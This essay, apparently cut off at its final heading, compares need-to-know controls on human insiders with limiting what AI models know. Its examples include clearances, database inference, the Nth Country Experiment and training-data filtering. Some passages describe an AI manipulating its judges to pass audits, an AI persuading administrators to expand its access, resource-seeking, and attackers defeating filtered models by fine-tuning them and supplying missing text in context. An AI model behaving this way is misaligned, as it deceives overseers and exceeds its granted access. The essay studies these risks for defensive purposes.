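# Why restricting what a trained model infers differs from restricting what a human insider knows

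## What is need-to-know, and why apply it to an AI model?

Need-to-know is the rule that a person, even one cleared for secrets, gets only the information the job requires. Armies and intelligence services use it to limit the harm that can be done by an insider, someone trusted with access to what an organisation wants to protect. Thousands of people helped plan the Normandy landings of 1944, but only a few knew the whole operation. Some AI safety researchers want to apply a similar rule to AI models by keeping out certain knowledge, such as human psychology or dangerous science. They reason that a model cannot misuse what it does not know.

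The need-to-know rule supplements a system of clearances. A clearance is an official finding that someone is trustworthy enough to see secrets up to a given level. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels for the United States (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how badly disclosure could damage national security. To see particular information, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and an official must then decide that the person requires that information to carry out or assist in a lawful government function. NIST's *need-to-know* glossary entry takes its definition of this decision from the order. For especially sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which are bodies of secret information open only to a named group of people. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files,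 even if they share an office.

Computing has a similar principle called least privilege. In its classic statement, from 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They pictured an airline whose reservations agent can change the booking of any passenger the agent can name, but cannot print the full passenger list. If the police want the list, their request has to reach a manager senior enough to judge it. Unlike least privilege, which limits what a user can do, need-to-know limits what a person can find out. In a filing system the two limits are nearly the same, because finding something out means opening a file.

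### One analyst, read in and read out

Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq holds a Top Secret clearance, and her office asks her to assess shipping in the Gulf. The best reporting is in a compartment with the codeword GRANITE, which was chosen because it reveals nothing. Her supervisor asks the compartment's owner to admit her. The owner agrees that she needs the reports for the task and adds her name to the authorization list. A security officer then "reads her in" by explaining what GRANITE covers and how to handle it, and has her sign a second nondisclosure agreement that mentions the codeword. From that day she can open GRANITE files in the document system, which logs every file she reads, prints or copies.

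Eight months later she moves to another desk, and the officer reads her out. He strikes her name from the list, closes her access, collects her papers and reminds her that she must still keep the secrets. If a GRANITE report later turns up in a newspaper, investigators can start from a list of the people who opened it.

This procedure makes sense only if five things hold, at least roughly.

1. Learning happens through an act of disclosure. The analyst knew nothing of GRANITE until the officer briefed her and the system opened the files, so there was a moment at which the organisation could have refused.
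2. Secrets are items that somebody can label. Obama's order required every classified document to show which of its portions are secret and at what level. Anyone who extracts or summarises such a document has to carry the markings over into the new one.
3. Access records show what the organisation gave a person. The log of opened files stands in for the contents of the analyst's head, which nobody can inspect.
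4. Each recipient is a separate person. One name on the list means one memory, and what the analyst reads on Monday does not reach her colleague unless she passes it on.
5. A recipient infers little beyond what the organisation discloses. People do deduce some protected facts from facts they may see, which specialists call the inference problem, but the rule can survive that if it stays rare and slow.

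Obama's order defined access more broadly than any such procedure can administer. InterPARES Trust's *EO 13526* page quotes the definition as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Read literally, that includes an analyst who could work out a secret from files she is allowed to open, and no authorization list records that kind of access.

### Compartments inside AI companies

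Some researchers also advocate need-to-know restrictions for AI companies' own secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect the techniques that make models more capable or cheaper to train. These techniques are hard to protect because some fit into a few sentences, and they exist in chat messages and in people's heads as well as in code. The study therefore organises its whole scheme around compartments, which grow stricter from the second of its five security levels to the fifth.

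The study follows an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. Without any controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, managers maintain need-to-know as a habit, so the head of the recipe team sends her only a summary, which is all her work requires. Level 3 adds codewords, authorization lists and a nondisclosure agreement for each compartment. A cleared colleague now writes a sanitized summary, and monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches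 her on removable media under a two-person rule.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which level to apply to each secret. Their scheme is based on a literature scan and the judgement of 20 specialists, not on a count of leaks prevented. The specialists agreed strongly about compartments but disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concede that the strictest level fits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

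Nearly all of this concerns staff, but one measure at level 2 addresses the risk of secrets leaking through the model itself. Companies should not use sensitive techniques indiscriminately as training data for models that outsiders can query. They should review each such use and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the secret. The whole model has to stay inside because, given how training works, nobody can simply remove the sensitive material afterwards.

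### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in context

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs huge amounts of text through the model and makes it predict each next word or word fragment. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Iraq is Baghdad", and after the first five words the model gives "Baghdad" a probability of 0.20. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. An algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, then adjusts each one slightly in its direction. If the probability rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39. The process repeats over trillions of words and fragments.

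A model learns that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq when training adjusts its weights to predict such sentences well, without anyone entering the fact. It learns grammar, chemistry and a good deal about how people behave in the same way. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, then adjusts the weights again to turn the raw predictor into an assistant.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the text the model has in front of it while it works, such as a question, a set of instructions or an attached report. Knowledge in the context can be controlled much like a paper file. A report has a title and an owner, and a system can supply it to one user and withhold it from another. If the system deletes the report at the end of a session, the next session starts without it. Knowledge in the weights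 can't be controlled in these ways. No single number stores the fact about Baghdad, the markings on the original document don't carry over into the weights, and every user of the model draws on the same weights.

Intelligence agencies have already run into this difference. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets*, German (2026) interviewed Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems. Raymond's example is again an Iraq analyst, who has no need to read reports from agents in China. If her agency trained one assistant on all its files, she could ask it for those agents' real names, and "compartmentalization goes out the window".

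Such companies sell retrieval-augmented generation as the remedy, which keeps secrets in the model's context rather than its weights. The analyst types a question about warships in the Gulf. The system searches a library that contains only documents she may see and gives the relevant passages to an ordinary commercial model on secure servers, and the model writes its answer from them. Many of these systems then erase the question and answer. If she asks about agents in China, the system finds no document in the library, and the model has nothing in its weights either, as long as nobody trained it on such files.

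This part of Raymond's case is sound, though he has a product to sell, because computer systems have controlled who may open which library for decades. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the remaining difficulty to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but feed it less and it cannot do its job. Retrieval also protects only secrets that were never in the training data. Most of what safety researchers would like to keep out of a model, especially human psychology, is in ordinary books and web pages, and pretraining has already put it into the weights.

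### The case for keeping a model ignorant

An intelligence agency worries that the wrong person will get a secret out of the model. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) worried instead about what a powerful system might do with its own knowledge of people. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Their term "human model" covers anything in such a system that represents how people think, judge and behave, such as an accurate predictor of whether a person would approve of a described outcome. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what people approve of with limited time and information. A human model captures approval, and a system that aims for approval can get it without producing what people would want on reflection.

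Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers have a powerful AI system that they believe, without being certain, to be safe. They run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on stranger invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should let it plan the real city depends a good deal on whether it models people. If the system has information about transport but none about its judges, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it also has information about what persuades its judges, a bad design can look good too, which makes the audit less independent. They compare the two cases to a student who has studied the subject and one who has studied past exam papers.

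Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Now suppose the system has a model of the engineers who judge its designs, and as a result they approve 80 per cent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. This calculation holds the share of good designs fixed, but a system that understands passengers may well produce better designs to begin with. If 90 per cent of its designs are good, an approved one is good 91 per cent of the time, which makes up for the whole loss. The argument is therefore strongest where engineers have least reason to trust the system's output before they inspect it.

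Even if a system knows nothing about its judges, their audit is not perfectly independent. When engineers reject a flawed design, repair it and try again, they select for systems that pass inspection, including those that pass by luck. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but judge the pressure to be much weaker than in a system that optimises against its own model of its judges.

Their other main argument is that engineers may build a system slightly different from the one they designed, so they should want similar systems to be safe too. A system that predicts people accurately is similar to one that uses those predictions to manipulate them, find loopholes they overlook or hide what it is doing. Systems similar to one that pursues an abstract puzzle are less alarming. In the extreme case, a sign error makes the system maximise the opposite of its goal, which would be useless if the goal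 were a puzzle score but catastrophic if it were to satisfy human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged the difficulties. Even a very capable theorem prover does not obviously lead to a better world, since somebody still has to turn human purposes into tasks that mention no humans. A model can also learn about people from the tasks themselves. A transit system is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever composed it. Ignorance may also reduce performance, an old complaint about need-to-know among people. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, the operators of the calculating machines worked slowly when they weren't told what the numbers meant. Richard Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, and by his account they began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision.

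The two authors said their case was not decisive and asked mainly for more research. As a practical step, they suggested training systems in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. But the leading models of 2026 are all trained first on human text. The main part of the proposal still in use is data filtering, the removal of chosen material from training data.

### Does oversight itself teach a system about people?

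In February 2021, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated the matter with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but he objected to blaming safety methods that rely on human feedback. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its job. In his view, a physics system will learn little about humans even if humans train it, while a marketing system will learn a great deal under any training method.

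Garrabrant replied that overseeing a system also teaches it about people. If the overseers of the physics system judge its reasoning as well as its answers, their judgements contain information about how humans think. The system absorbs that information as it learns to satisfy them, even though the physics has nothing to do with humans. Shah agreed, and said he had not appreciated this when the conversation began. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he said he had made up, and a marketing system perhaps 1 per cent more.

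The concession shows a conflict between two safety measures. If overseers judge only a system's results, the system knows less about the overseers, but its reasoning goes unsupervised. Shah thought the benefit wasn't worth the loss of supervision. He also doubted that a system could learn to reason well in general without learning from humans, since the alternative resembles rerunning evolution.

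He also thought that keeping systems ignorant would stop protecting people as the systems grew more capable. A physics system somewhat cleverer than people might be safe because it knows nothing about them, but a vastly cleverer one with its own goals would seek resources and study whatever stood in its way, and it could learn about humans quickly. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He wanted to keep systems ignorant only until people had better tools, and admitted that in a sense this postpones the problem.

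By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed from the one he gave in 2019 to which distinctions an overseer can draw. He thought it might be feasible, with two decades of effort, to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but telling whether it models people to help them or to manipulate them looked hopeless to him. Compartments follow the same logic, since a flat prohibition is easier to police than a rule about proper use. Both also require someone who can detect violations.

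Shah and Garrabrant did not reach agreement. Shah thought the human-feedback approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the alternative, and would not have moved resources away from it. Garrabrant was satisfied with neither approach, but wanted to keep pursuing both because they carry different kinds of risk. Much of their disagreement was about how well humans could oversee a system that understands them, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

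### Carrying personnel security over to AI

Martin and Mercer (2025) approach the question from a security perspective in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Paul Martin once ran the British government's authority on protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider more narrowly than usual, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". They then consider which standard protective measures have an AI counterpart. Most of their comparisons concern conduct or character: honesty tests, monitoring, psychometrics and reporting channels. The few that concern knowledge are the most relevant to need-to-know.

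One is the gradual build-up of access. Employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions, which security specialists call privilege creep, and they remember what they have read. Martin and Mercer expect an AI system to start from a worse position, because organisations deploy such systems to work through more data than a person could. It might also persuade a systems manager to grant it more access. They therefore ask for designs that minimise hidden growth in access, but warn that access controls are never perfect. In this passage the AI system is much like the analyst with her GRANITE files, and the ordinary tools apply.

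The comparison between a human insider and a model starts to weaken with vetting. A vetting officer looks into a candidate's debts, travel and criminal associates to decide whether the candidate deserves trust before anything is disclosed. Martin and Mercer suggest that the nearest equivalent for a model may be to assess the datasets used to train it. But those datasets are also the source of most of what the model knows, so the disclosure has already happened by the time the inspection begins. In a particularly awkward example, Martin and Mercer note that an AI insider's training data has probably included every publicly known insider case, along with whatever those cases teach about avoiding detection.

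Their list of measures for human staff includes exit procedures, but their list for AI has no equivalent. They think it implausible that an AI system could go on doing harm after its removal, as a resentful former employee can. That is reasonable if the owner actually deletes the system, and in that respect a model is easier to handle than the analyst, who still remembers what she learned after she leaves. It does not cover a model that stays in service after its owner decides that it should no longer know something.

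AI models can work out things that were not in their training data. For example, they now prove theorems whose proofs were in no dataset. An organisation therefore cannot apply need-to-know to a model just by reading through the training data beforehand and removing whatever the job does not require. That would work if Martin and Mercer were still right that AI systems "only 'know' what people have put into the vast datasets".

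## Did need-to-know ever stop people from working out secrets?

Human insiders also work out things that nobody told them, and need-to-know never fully prevented it. Database security specialists studied this inference problem closely because some government databases held both open and secret records and served users with different clearances. They also studied the aggregation problem, where a collection can be more sensitive than any item in it. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes both problems from ordinary leaks, in which somebody breaks through a security mechanism or hands over a file. In inference and aggregation, every mechanism works and every user follows the rules, but the permitted facts reveal the secret when someone combines them.

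### A telephone directory and a fighter pilot

The usual example of aggregation is the CIA telephone directory. A single entry matters little, but the agency classifies the whole book. Ashby and colleagues ask what such a rule protects. It could be the size of each office, the size of the agency or the names of a few special employees, and until somebody decides, nobody can say how many pages are too many. They describe the same problem with a list of Army units. The facts about each unit are open and the full list is secret, perhaps because it would show how much fighting the Army can do. But someone who counted only the communications units might arrive at a similar estimate. The Army can't prevent this by classifying every unit's details, since its daily business depends on their being open. Some researchers considered such rules unsound in principle, and Ashby and colleagues knew of no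 effective way to enforce them.

*Double Blind Comparisons* (2011), a cryptography paper, gives an example with two records. A military personnel database lists the holder of service number C55-111-555 as a CF-18 fighter pilot. A medical database lists the holder of the same number as four months pregnant. Anyone who joins the records learns that the unit has a pilot who cannot fly combat missions, which neither database states. The inference also needs a fact from outside both databases, that pregnant pilots don't fly such missions. Ashby and colleagues point out that real adversaries use common knowledge and common sense, though many researchers simplified their task by assuming that an adversary knows only what the database contains.

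Need-to-know would help by keeping the two databases apart. *Double Blind Comparisons* objects that this would also remove much of the reason for collecting the data, because a flight dispatcher needs an answer that depends on both databases. Removing names and numbers also does not reliably prevent people from linking the files. The paper cites the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney, who found that date of birth, five-digit postcode and gender together uniquely identify about 87 per cent of Americans. She used them to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts.

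The paper's remedy is an encryption scheme that lets the two database administrators match records only if both cooperate. The dispatcher learns that the pilot is unavailable, but not why. But the medical administrator may still guess from the wording of the question that the patient is aircrew. The scheme also relies on a mathematical conjecture that the paper does not prove.

### Finding a salary from two totals

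Suppose a payroll database does not show individual salaries but does show the total for a group. A colleague asks for the total for an office of ten people and gets 700,000, then asks for the total without the newest employee and gets 620,000. The newest employee therefore earns 80,000. A minimum group size would not have helped, because both questions covered at least nine people.

The administrator could also refuse any question whose group shares more than one person with an earlier group, but a user could still work out a salary from the totals that are allowed. Suppose Anna and Ben earn 150,000 together, Anna and Carl 140,000, and Ben and Carl 130,000. Adding the first two totals, subtracting the third and halving the result gives Anna's salary, again 80,000. With larger groups a user needs more questions, but can often still work out one person's salary.

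*Secure Databases* (1979) describes the general problem using one set for what a user already knows, some of which may come from outside the database, and another for what the user must not know. Each answer enlarges the first set, and security fails as soon as the two overlap. To apply this test strictly, an administrator would have to track everything each user knows, which no access log records.

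The payroll inference is certain, but an adversary can often infer a secret only with some probability. Ashby and colleagues therefore treat inference as a risk to manage, with officials estimating how likely a user is to reach a secret under a given set of controls and weighing that against the drawbacks of stricter ones. They name the insider as the main threat, but the research they surveyed dealt only with people who lacked clearance or formal admission to a compartment. It didn't cover everyday need-to-know, where the holder of a document decides whether a cleared colleague needs it. No one had therefore studied how to stop that colleague from working out the contents herself.

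### What a refusal gives away

Withholding a fact can also reveal something. In *Cover Story Management*, Cuppens and Gabillon (2014) give the example of an employee, Dupont, whose salary of 2,000 is secret. If an uncleared user asks for it and the database replies that the user is not allowed to know, the user learns that Dupont has a secret salary, which may be what the administrator wanted to hide. A blank would reveal the same thing if the user can see that Dupont is an employee and knows that every employee has a salary. Cuppens and Gabillon therefore have the database give uncleared users a false figure of 1,500 and tell cleared users that it is false. This hides the secret but puts a false figure into records that uncleared staff may rely on.

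In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for recent American and British papers on nuclear fission and noticed that they had stopped appearing. He knew the field well enough to infer from their absence, without help from spies, that the research had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Moscow did not depend on his reasoning, because Soviet intelligence already had reports from spies in Britain.

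The FBI has had a similar difficulty with the Freedom of Information Act, the US law under which anyone can request government records. In rare cases, the act lets the FBI answer "No Records" even though it holds sensitive records on the subject. The FBI also keeps notes on how its staff processed each request, and some people requested those notes. The FBI feared that a clever requester could use them to identify the rare cases, and so learn of an investigation or an informant. It first withheld all such notes from the previous 25 years if they concerned requests for investigative files, so that a refusal would reveal nothing. The federal trial court in Washington rejected this policy as inconsistent with the act. In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), the court was still considering a narrower version and acknowledged that the FBI's underlying problem remained.

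### The mosaic theory

In US secrecy law, the mosaic theory is the argument that harmless pieces of information can add up to a harmful picture. Agencies use it to justify withholding the pieces. Senior Circuit Judge Williams wrote in a 2019 opinion that William Webster, then director of the FBI, had raised the theory in a 1982 article. Webster described an FBI test called Operation Mosaic, which concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act.

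David Pozen criticised the theory in the Yale Law Journal while he was still a law student, and explained his objections in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. He accepted that some facts become dangerous in combination with others, but objected that the argument can cover "pretty much anything", since almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because a person requesting a document has nothing definite to answer when an agency says that an unknown adversary might use it in an unknown way. Pozen expected agencies to turn to the theory when their other grounds for secrecy were weak.

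Pozen's worst example was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public because details from them might help terrorists. The court accepted this without looking at individual hearings and, by Pozen's account, said that it could not see the mosaic itself. By 2005 he knew of only one freedom of information case in which the government had argued the mosaic theory and lost. In that case, Gerstein v. Department of Justice, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could use without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern. The court did its own analysis, was not convinced of the danger and ordered the release.

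Pozen's interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, raised the objection that intelligence agencies are better placed than judges to know what an adversary could piece together. Pozen replied that courts should defer to plausible claims but still test them. He also conceded that the government wins most national security cases, whatever theory it uses, so its record does not prove that the mosaic argument is unusually powerful. The payroll example shows that the mosaic theory correctly describes inference. The theory is much less useful for deciding what to withhold, because it applies to facts in general and does not identify the dangerous ones.

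### What the rules say about compilations

The current US rule is narrower than the mosaic theory. Under Obama's 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the items do not reveal on their own. That relationship must itself meet the ordinary standards for secrecy. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do, so it should not be enough to say that an unknown adversary might use it in some unknown way.

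The fighter pilot's two records would probably pass this test, because together they reveal something new and an official could explain how it might help an enemy. In routine cases, staff apply existing guidance on what is secret, under the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010). If the compilation reveals something the guidance does not cover, they must refer it to an official with the power to classify new information. The 2009 order still defines the rules, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026* teaches Pentagon staff that combining unclassified information may make it classified.

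Some specialists thought that agencies should not classify such compilations. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that an agency that leaves an item unclassified has decided that it need not keep the item from an adversary. The adversary can then gather all the items and compile them independently. In his view, classifying the agency's own compilation costs money, protects nothing and makes staff take real secrets less seriously. He compared a secret to a jigsaw picture. If the picture is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too. So where a list of the unclassified titles of secret defence projects would reveal research trends, he would classify some of the titles. He made an exception for a compiler who adds expert judgement, because the compilation contains something that was not in the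 pieces.

Quist also argued that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing many does none either. This works only if damage is additive, which is doubtful for the CIA's telephone directory, where one entry reveals nothing about the agency's size but all of them together reveal it exactly. Quist would respond by classifying enough entries to prevent an accurate count. Ashby and colleagues explain that agencies resist this because they have to deal with outsiders efficiently, and that most rules classifying only the complete collection are a compromise between secrecy and daily work. Quist's approach is better where an adversary can easily gather the pieces, because classifying only the complete collection works only if nobody assembles it independently.

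### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began to test whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of how many more countries would get the bomb. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) is an insider account, though censors have removed most of it. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started on the project in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had earned doctorates in physics in 1964, in subjects remote from weapons, such as the behaviour of liquid helium.

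Dobson and Selden had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, a term nobody defined further. They could read anything unclassified. Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments for them, using only open techniques, and answered exactly what they asked. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by a facial expression. They later said that coming up with the right questions had been a major part of the problem.

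The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a great advantage over those of the Second World War because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) recalls that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off". No clearance system could make that fact secret again. The experiment's physicists also had two decades of published research that their predecessors had lacked.

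The laboratory planned for the experiment to last one year, but it ran for three, ending in April 1967. Much of the work was part-time, so the total by December 1966 was about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documents. This total is a poor guide to the minimum effort, since the physicists had deliberately chosen a harder approach than they needed, partly because it was more interesting. The laboratory's reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results.

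The physicists' own work was secret from the moment they produced it, because US law treats most information about nuclear explosives as restricted, whoever develops it and from whatever sources. This principle is called "born classified". The laboratory therefore had to give the three men clearances for ideas they had not yet had. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that government reviewers also removed the bibliography of open publications. The list of useful publications was classified even though each one was unclassified, much as with the telephone directory.

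Historians disagree about whether the design would have worked. Burr treated the experiment as a success, based on press interviews with the participants. Dobson recalled that after the final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told the physicists the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, objected that this was a memory of a remark made decades earlier. In what remains of the official 1967 report, he found no sign that anyone but the physicists expected the design to perform as planned. Eby and Germain had checked two of the physicists' figures with computer programs the physicists could not use, disagreed with both, and called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons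 at most. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) leaves the outcome undetermined.

Documents that the National Security Archive has since published suggest that officials at the time considered the experiment a success. Frank told audiences in 1968 that the experiment had used only open sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department announcement of a briefing described the result as a workable design. Neither document shows what standard the officials applied, and a design can be workable even if its designers are wrong about the yield. The experiment does suggest that capable outsiders could work out much of a closely guarded secret using a library.

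### Why the rule was useful all the same

When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints. Designers learn part of their craft through practice and criticism from senior colleagues, which they can't get from reading. A country with a complete design would still have needed the nuclear material, which remains the biggest obstacle. Most secrets are easier to infer than this one, but someone still has to suspect that a secret exists, gather the relevant information and spend time working it out.

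Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection this gave. Suppose 1,000 people can see all the pieces of a secret. One in 50 has the skill to combine them, one in 20 has the time, and one in 100 would misuse the result. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 1,000 / (50 × 20 × 100), or 0.01. An organisation can accept that risk and use need-to-know against a more common danger, the person who reads a secret file and passes it on. If everyone had the skill and the time, as a workforce of capable AI agents might, the expected number would be 10.

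## How does a model come to know what nobody told it?

The AI agents in that last calculation would know a great deal before anyone gave them a file. The analyst learned about GRANITE because somebody decided to tell her, but nobody decides which facts a model keeps from pretraining. Developers choose the text in bulk, and the model is trained to predict all of it in the same way, whether it is a tide table, a chemistry lecture or a love letter.

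The security officer can write down what his briefing covered, but a developer who has finished pretraining has no such list of what the model knows. The developer has a file of billions of numbers, and can find out what the model knows only by testing it or trying to interpret those numbers.

What a model learns can surprise the people who assembled its training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents. A few of these contained scraps of French, such as a writer remarking that he was not the cleverest man in the world but, as they say in French, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". GPT-2 picked up some basic French from these scraps. Nobody had decided to teach it the language, and a list of each document's main language would have shown only English.

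Developers keep some records of a model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written to comply with European Union law, discloses the types and quantities of data used to train one of the leading models. This is the nearest public equivalent of the log of files that the analyst opened, but it is much less useful to an investigator. Her log might contain a few hundred reports, and she probably remembers the gist of most of them. The model's training data runs to trillions of words, and a record of it doesn't show what the model retained.

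### Refusing access before training starts

Data filtering is the closest a developer can come to refusing a model access to information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it openly and in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but lacked specialist knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon. They used related but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Their procedure had four steps.

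1. They made a blocklist, a list of suspicious terms, by having an existing language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A program then searched all the training data for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which settled the matter for 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents.
2. A classifier, here a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the documents that the blocklist had caught. It estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material, so that harmless biology could go back in.
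3. The program removed every document that scored above a set threshold.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left, and trained another on the unfiltered data for comparison.

In practice, they skipped the classifier for the main stage of pretraining and removed everything the blocklist caught, 8.42 per cent of the documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping text they meant to remove. In a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text, they compared the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36 per cent of the documents, with the blocklist plus the classifier, which removed 4.96 per cent.

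The classifier used only about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. A bigger drawback is that the developer has to choose which subjects to keep out before training. The owner of GRANITE can refuse the next applicant at any time, but a developer who thinks of another subject after training has to train the model again.

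O'Brien and colleagues needed a test of the filter that a model couldn't pass by guessing. They started from WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Random guessing gets 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. On this version the filtered models did about as well as chance.

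O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But the models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and they stopped training once the unfiltered one got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, so there was not much specialist knowledge to lose. They also warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

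### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. They fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of specialist text. This took 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training throughout. Methods applied after training to suppress knowledge had usually failed within a few hundred steps, some even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology.

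O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. The researchers think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Getting that text would plausibly be hard for a lone amateur, but much less so for a government that already employs the experts.

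O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false information, much as Cuppens and Gabillon's database gives a false salary for Dupont. They had a language model rewrite the specialist documents with errors, some subtle and some gross, and mixed the results into the data for the final stage of training. The false documents slowed later relearning slightly at best, and did not clearly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning a filtered model on them often raised its test score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text about the subject helped the model guess better, even when the claims in it were wrong.

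### A filtered model with an open book

Filtering affects only the weights, so a user can still put the missing information into the context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper and chosen to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They could still read and reason, so they could learn from it as an intelligent reader learns about an unfamiliar field from a textbook.

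Circuit breaking, one of the methods for suppressing knowledge after training, disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so the model answers badly even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find a passage and give it to a model could also read it themselves. That limits the harm when the passage contains a complete answer. It is less reassuring when the user has twenty passages and can't see how they fit together, because then the model supplies the skill the user lacks.

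The open-book result can be an advantage for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer could filter a subject out of the weights, keep the material in a separate library, and let the model consult it only for users the developer trusts. Filtering would extend the protection of Raymond's retrieval systems to knowledge the model would otherwise have picked up from the open web. The developer could again control each disclosure and log which document was consulted for which user.

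Rathi and Radford suggest a related scheme with two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing subject, instead of starting from scratch. They estimate that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

### Removing words instead of documents

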